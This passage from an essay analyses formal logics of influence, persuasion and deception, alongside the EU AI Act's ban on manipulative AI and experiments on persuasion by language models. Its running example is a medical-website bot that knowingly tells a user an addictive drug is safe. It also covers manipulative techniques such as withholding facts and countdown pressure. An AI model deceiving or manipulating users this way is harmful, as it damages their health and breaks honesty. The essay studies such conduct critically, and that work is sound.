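The definitions of influence so far don't mention what the influencer knows or wants. Suppose the banana in the fruit example belongs to a stranger, and agent 1 eats the apple without knowing that agent 2 exists. Agent 1 has still influenced agent 2 to take the banana. If influencing another agent to commit a violation were enough for responsibility, agent 1 would be responsible for a theft that nobody in that position could have expected.

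In criminal law, the requirement of a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*, excludes such cases. Kutz regards it as one of the main limits on accomplice liability, since almost any act can help somebody commit a crime. Its strictness varies between legal systems. In Britain and the Commonwealth, it is enough to know that one's act will tend to aid or encourage the crime. The dominant rule in the United States requires that one act for the purpose of aiding or encouraging it. In a 1938 case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an accomplice must "associate himself with the venture". A shopkeeper who knowingly sells a crowbar to a burglar, without caring what the burglar does with it, meets the British condition but not the American one.

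In 2011, Jan Broersen began to distinguish modes of *mens rea* in STIT logic. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) builds on his three categories. Causal responsibility depends on who brought about a result, informational responsibility on whether they did so knowingly, and motivational responsibility on whether they did so intentionally. The corresponding formulas for actions are [i stit]φ, Kᵢ[i stit]φ and Iᵢ[i stit]φ, where K stands for knowledge and I for intention.

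These formulas concern an agent's own results, but we can replace [i stit]φ with an influence formula. Agent 1, who ate the apple without knowing the effect, then has only causal responsibility for the theft. A customer who knows that 20 euros will make the bot buy the drug also has informational responsibility, and one who intends this has motivational responsibility as well. Lorini and Sartor studied the influencer's knowledge in their 2021 paper with Bonnet and Leturc.

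Ramírez Abarca and Broersen have a parallel set of formulas for omissions, and the causal one is too weak. It is φ ∧ ¬[i stit]¬φ, meaning that φ is true and i did not see to it that φ was false. The second half adds nothing, because if φ is true then nobody has guaranteed that it is false. Everyone is therefore causally responsible, by omission, for everything that is true. This is the reverse of the problem with failing to exercise control, where the formula requires that the agent could have acted but not that anything went wrong. The weakness of the omission formula does not carry over to blame, because they blame agents only where those agents had an obligation. They define an agent's obligations as whatever all of the agent's best available actions would bring about, so nobody has an obligation that they could not have met.

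Lorini and Sartor assign the least blame to an agent who neither knew nor intended, and the most to one who did both. In between, they treat knowing without intending as more blameworthy than intending without knowing. The American rule reverses these two. Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, someone who tries to help with the purpose of promoting a crime can be an accomplice even if the help has no effect. The shopkeeper who knows about the burglary but does not care is not an accomplice under this rule.

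Knowledge of influence is also a demanding condition. Someone who offers a bribe and thinks it will probably work does not know that it makes the crime the only rational choice, and so does not bear informational responsibility. The British rule is less strict because it requires only knowledge that the act will *tend* to help. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, likewise requires that the agent caused the outcome and was aware, in some form, of the action's *possible* moral consequences. Either standard could cover this briber if the definition of influence allowed for probabilities.

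Long chains of agents widen the gap between what a person causes and what they know. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a user who sets up an AI agent that takes on further agents, which may create others. With each step, the user's instructions are further from the eventual act, and intent would be harder to prove in court. If influence passes down the whole chain, the user could be causally responsible for a crime at the far end while knowing only about the first agent.

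## Influence through beliefs and manipulation by AI systems

An agent can influence another by changing what the other stands to gain, as a briber does, or what the other believes, as an adviser or a liar does. In their 2021 JURIX paper on control, Lorini and Sartor leave "psychological influence" to later work, but a few months earlier they had presented a paper with Grégory Bonnet and Christopher Leturc that models the kind that works through beliefs. Bonnet and colleagues distinguish persuasion, which is knowingly bringing it about that another agent believes something, from regimentation, which is influencing an agent by adding or removing options.

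Their example contains both. John has back pain, and a bot on a medical website tells him that a drug will remove all his pain without ever causing dependency. The bot knows that the drug is addictive. John buys it and starts taking it. Then his wife, also named Ann, learns that the pills are dangerous and removes them from the closet.

### Actions, beliefs and two kinds of rationality

Unlike ordinary STIT logic, the new logic has names for actions, such as suggesting, taking and hiding, and a history is a sequence of such actions by all the agents. A formula can therefore express both that the bot got John to take the drug and how it did so.

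An agent knows whatever is true in every situation it cannot rule out. Before the bot decides whether to recommend the drug, it cannot rule out either choice, so it does not know that John will read a recommendation. Once it has decided to recommend the drug, it knows that he will. The operator Kᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ stands for this second kind of knowledge, which takes the agent's own choice as given.

Belief is weaker than knowledge. An agent considers some of the histories it cannot rule out to be plausible, and it believes whatever is true in all the plausible ones. John may be unable to rule out histories in which the pills are dangerous, but still believe that the pills are safe because he considers those histories implausible.

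Each history is good, neutral or bad for each agent. John wants to be rid of his pain and does not want to be addicted, so a history is good for him if it brings relief without addiction, bad if it brings addiction without relief, and neutral otherwise. This scale is too coarse to distinguish relief with addiction from pain without addiction, so the example has to stipulate separately that addiction is bad for John.

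A rational agent can be optimistic or pessimistic. An optimistic agent picks an option whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as that of any other option. A pessimistic agent compares the worst plausible outcomes instead. Suppose John thinks that the pill may cure him without addicting him (good) or may addict him and leave him in pain (bad). Without the pill, he expects to be in pain but not addicted (neutral). He takes the pill if he is an optimist but not if he is a pessimist. Neither kind of agent weighs probabilities, so an optimist takes the pill however small the chance of a cure, as long as he considers a cure plausible.

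### Persuasion, deception and smooth-talking

Influence and persuasion have parallel definitions:

- Influence is Kᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ[i dstit]X[j rstit]φ. Agent i knowingly and deliberately sees to it that, at the next step, j's choice will guarantee φ if j is rational. There is one version for optimistic and one for pessimistic rationality.
- Persuasion is Kᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ[i dstit]XBⱼφ. Agent i knowingly and deliberately sees to it that, at the next step, j will believe φ.

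Persuasion includes both creating a new belief and causing someone to keep one they would otherwise have dropped. Bonnet and colleagues describe influence as intentional, but the formula requires only knowledge, so foreseen side effects also count.

The remaining notions add conditions to persuasion.

| Notion | Condition added to persuasion | Formula for the condition | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
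| Deception | i believes that φ is false | BᵢX¬φ | a student invents family commitments to excuse missed work |
| Smooth-talking | i does not know whether φ is true | ¬KᵢᵖᵒˢᵗXφ ∧ ¬KᵢᵖᵒˢᵗX¬φ | a journalist spreads a rumour without having any idea whether it is true |
| Malevolent deception | deception, and i believes that things go badly for j if j believes φ | BᵢX¬φ ∧ BᵢX(Bⱼφ → badⱼ) | a charlatan sells a miracle cure for baldness |
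| Benevolent deception | deception, and i believes that things go well for j if j believes φ | BᵢX¬φ ∧ BᵢX(Bⱼφ → goodⱼ) | an atheist philosopher promises heaven to citizens who behave morally |
| Reckless deception | deception, and i knows neither of these things about j | BᵢX¬φ ∧ ¬KᵢᵖᵒˢᵗX(Bⱼφ → goodⱼ) ∧ ¬KᵢᵖᵒˢᵗX(Bⱼφ → badⱼ) | a politician makes a false promise about a policy without knowing whether the policy will do good |

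Smooth-talking corresponds to what other logicians call "bullshitting". Bonnet and colleagues want it to exclude anyone who believes φ or believes its negation, but their formula excludes only people who know whether φ is true. A doctor who believes on good evidence that a treatment will work, but cannot be certain, therefore counts as smooth-talking when she persuades a patient that it will. Replacing knowledge with belief in both clauses would exclude her. The definition of reckless deception has the same flaw, since a deceiver who believes but does not know that the lie will do harm counts as both malevolent and reckless.

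The malevolence condition has a different weakness, which is that its "if … then" formula is true whenever the second half is true. Someone who tells a comforting lie to a dying patient therefore counts as a malevolent deceiver, because they expect the patient's history to be bad whatever the patient believes. To exclude such cases, the formula would need to add that the belief makes things worse.

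### From persuasion to influence

According to the paper's main result, i influences j to choose option a if two conditions hold. First, i persuades j that a may turn out well and that no other option can. Second, i knows that j will be able to choose a and will be optimistically rational. An optimist compares options by their best plausible outcomes, and only a has a good one, so choosing anything else would be irrational.

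The result is not quite right, because influence must make a difference to what someone rationally chooses, and a change of belief may not. Suppose John already thought that the pill would do little and that going without it would end badly, so he was going to take it anyway. The bot then convinces him that it is an excellent remedy. This changes his belief about the pill but not his rational choice, so the bot has persuaded him without influencing him to take it. The proof passes from "i deliberately sees to it that j has this belief" to "i deliberately sees to it that j chooses a if rational". That step is invalid for the deliberative stit, because an agent can deliberately bring something about without deliberately bringing about its consequences, which may have been inevitable. The result needs the further premise that i knows it could have acted so that a would not be j's only rational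 choice.

The premise that the bot knows, independently of its own choice, that John will be rational is also too strong. In this logic, whatever an agent knows in this way holds on every history through the moment, so there would be no history on which John reads the message and refuses the pill. Once he read the message, taking the pill would be his only option, which conflicts with the paper's explanation that a persuaded agent could have acted differently. The reasoning works without this premise, since influence concerns only what John does *if* he is rational. Dropping it leaves John able to refuse.

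### The bot's message and the hidden pills

In the example, the bot knows John believes that if it recommends the drug, taking the drug is the only way to end his pain and will not make him addicted. It also knows that he has the drug and that Ann is not hiding it yet. Once the bot recommends the drug, John believes that taking it is his only good option. Bonnet and colleagues derive that the bot influences him to take it. They also derive that the bot deceives him malevolently, given the added premise that it knows the drug is addictive and addiction is bad for John.

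Under these premises, the message persuades John by activating a belief he already had about what would follow if the bot made a recommendation. It doesn't create his trust in the bot. After every action, each agent discards the histories on which that action did not occur and keeps its other opinions, unless it had considered the event implausible in every respect. In that case, all the remaining histories become plausible. The logic therefore describes what follows from John's trust in the bot, but not why he trusts it or what wording would win his trust.

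At the next step, Ann hides the pills, so John can only do nothing. An agent's only option is automatically rational for both optimists and pessimists. Ann therefore influences John not to take the drug. This does not conflict with the bot's influence, because the two influences concern successive steps.

Under the 2014 definition, Ann would not have influenced John, because that definition requires that the influenced agent could have acted otherwise, and John cannot take pills he doesn't have. Regimentation can meet the 2014 definition if it leaves more than one option, as in the fruit example. The new definition conveniently covers every removal of options with one formula. But it drops the condition that made influence compatible with the other agent's freedom, so locking someone in a room counts as influencing them to stay there.

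### The ban on manipulative techniques

Bonnet and colleagues hope their definitions will help regulators identify the online interactions that need limits. The most direct test is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*. The article's first prohibition, point (a), concerns manipulation, and each of its conditions has at best an approximate counterpart in the logic.

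| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | Closest notion in the logic | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | deception | The logic has no subliminal techniques, and a deceiver must believe that what it conveys is false |
| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | influence | Influence requires knowledge of the effect but no impairment |
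| The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken | the outer [i dstit] in influence | In the logic, it is enough that some other choice by the influencer would not have guaranteed the result |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others | malevolent deception | The logic considers only what the deceiver expects, and only for the person deceived |

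The drug-selling bot would probably meet all four conditions. A benevolent deceiver would not meet them all if its lie was unlikely to cause significant harm. An AI system that falsely told smokers that a single cigarette would ruin their holiday might be objectionable, but this ban is unlikely to cover it.

The two approaches differ most over honest mistakes. If a chatbot recommends the addictive drug because everything in its training data described it as safe, this cannot be deception in the logic, because the chatbot does not believe the claim is false. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even without intent to manipulate. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines treat false or misleading information as a deceptive technique if it has the objective or effect of deceiving people, although they may exclude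 incidental manipulation. The guidelines are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that each case must be assessed individually. A chatbot's honest mistake could therefore fall under the ban, and a regulator who relied on the logic's definition of deception would miss it.

The logic also has no equivalent of the Act's distinction between ordinary commerce and harmful manipulation. Recital 29 states that common and lawful commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. In the logic, an honest advertisement and a dishonest one can both be persuasion that leads to influence, and they differ only in what the advertiser believes.

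The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025 and been enforceable since 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, another article in the same series by the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left the wording on manipulation unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

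### Misleading people with the truth

Suppose the bot says only that most buyers had less pain after a week. This is true, but it leads John to conclude that the drug is safe. Bonnet and colleagues write that they do not explicitly model deception by telling the truth. Their definition still covers this case, because the bot knowingly brings it about that John believes the drug is safe, while itself believing that this is false. The definition does not mention statements, so it makes no difference whether what the bot said was true.

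The definition does not cover harmful persuasion that produces no false belief. Suppose John is an optimist who thinks that the drug might or might not be addictive. The bot tells him, truthfully, that the drug relieves pain. He now sees a plausible good outcome and takes it. The bot has not deceived him, because he believes nothing false, but it withheld the one fact that would have stopped him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises a similar worry about nudges that only inform people, since even choosing which information to present might be manipulative. Its example is nutrition labels, which may lead people to choose food for health rather than taste.

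A rival definition from formal work on dialogue between agents avoids this gap. It defines manipulation as intentionally moving an agent's beliefs in a predictable direction, with or without explicit falsehoods. The bot's silence about addiction then counts as manipulation, but so does a doctor's honest list of risks if she gives it to steer a patient away from a dangerous drug. Logicians who use such definitions therefore also consider whether the influencer hides something.

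Concealment is hard to add to Bonnet and colleagues' logic because all agents learn of every action as soon as it occurs. The bot can hide what it knows about the drug, and John may fail to realise that the message will influence him. But the logic cannot represent a website that secretly changes the order of its search results. Concealment also would not identify every case of manipulation. Some philosophers point out that manipulation can be open, as when someone makes a friend feel guilty until the friend gives in.

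### Experiments on persuasion by language models

Experiments measure how far a message from an AI system changes people's minds, which the logic takes for granted. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which researchers recruited participants online in August 2025 and randomly assigned each to one of two policy proposals, either to raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour or to let illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges.

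For the tuition proposal, participants either watched a video unrelated to politics, watched a human advocate argue in favour for 30 to 60 seconds, or had a text conversation with a chatbot that argued in favour. For the minimum wage, the chatbot argued against the increase. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot conversations to four models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, and measured attitudes to the policies immediately afterwards.

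The unrelated video provides a fixed alternative that stands for leaving the participant alone, which the definitions of influence lack. But the experiment measures only an average effect over many people. As with the shop's discount, a modest average effect might come from a few people on whom the message was certain to work. That would satisfy the 2014 definition, but the 2021 definitions also require the persuader to *know* that the message will work. A chatbot that sways one participant in ten does not know which one, so it does not count as persuading anyone under the 2021 definitions. Bonnet and colleagues would like to add degrees of belief to the logic. This would make John's opinions more realistic, but the persuader's knowledge and guarantee would also have to allow for degrees.

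Support for a higher minimum wage also partly reflects what a person wants, not just what they believe about the facts. In the logic, no action changes how good or bad a history is for anyone. So if a chatbot leads someone to care more about low-paid workers, the logic can only represent this as the person discovering something that was already good for them. The same applies to a companion chatbot that gradually makes its user want its company above all else.

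Influence concerns what people do, not only their attitudes, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both. Participants talked with an AI system about political topics. The researchers recorded their political actions and used seven-point scales to measure their attitudes to a petition and the organisation behind it. They also compared eight persuasion strategies. The conversations had sizeable effects on what people did. The researchers warn against inferring such effects from attitudes alone, because research in other fields has found that attitudes and actions do not always correspond.

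The result linking persuasion to influence suggests one reason why either might occur without the other. It requires a belief about the options, that signing may do some good and not signing cannot. A participant can come to agree with a campaign and still think that one more signature is pointless. Another may sign out of politeness, or to end the conversation, without changing their mind about the campaign. The second participant acts for reasons the persuader never mentioned, and persuasion in the logic's sense does not explain the signature.

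Many manipulative techniques bypass beliefs. Zhong et al. (2024), in *Regulating AI*, draw on cognitive psychology and behavioural economics to identify three subliminal and five manipulative techniques that AI systems could use, and propose changes to Article 5 to protect people better. Suppose a website shows John a countdown clock, and he buys the drug in a panic although he still believes that waiting would be better. His choice is irrational by his own standards. The definition of influence covers only what he does if he is rational, so it does not count the clock as influencing him to buy. Agents in this logic also believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so the logic cannot represent manipulation that exploits a mistake in reasoning. The model does allow for one common weakness, wishful thinking, because a persuader can lead an optimist to act by making a single good outcome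 seem plausible. Bonnet and colleagues mention emotions as a possible extension.

### Whether the bot knows anything

All these definitions attribute knowledge to the persuader, and the definition of deception also attributes a belief to it. Bonnet and colleagues anticipate the objection that a bot has neither. They reply that they are mainly interested in artificial agents and that terms such as "persuader" and "mental state" are "just shortcuts that we use for convenience". Formally, this reply is fair. In the model, an agent knows something simply if it is true in every situation the modeller has assigned to that agent, so even a thermostat could have knowledge in this sense.

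Attributing beliefs to an AI system works well for a simple bot. If the seller's database lists the drug as addictive and the bot checks that entry before sending a message that denies it, an investigator can tell what the bot "knows" by reading the code. A language model has no such entry. An investigator could instead test its behaviour, for example by checking whether it describes the drug as addictive when a pharmacist asks and as harmless when a customer does. But its answers may vary with the wording of the question, and then it is unclear which of them expresses its belief. The verdict depends on that belief, because it is the only thing that separates deception from honest error in the definitions.

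The relevant knowledge might instead be held by the company that runs the chatbot. Bonnet and colleagues note that automated persuaders may serve the goals of the people behind them. If the company told the chatbot to deny the risk of addiction, it knows about the false claim. But if it only trained the chatbot to sell as much as possible, and the false claim emerged from the training, the company may not know that the chatbot makes it. John would be just as addicted, but neither the company nor the chatbot would clearly meet the definition of a deceiver.
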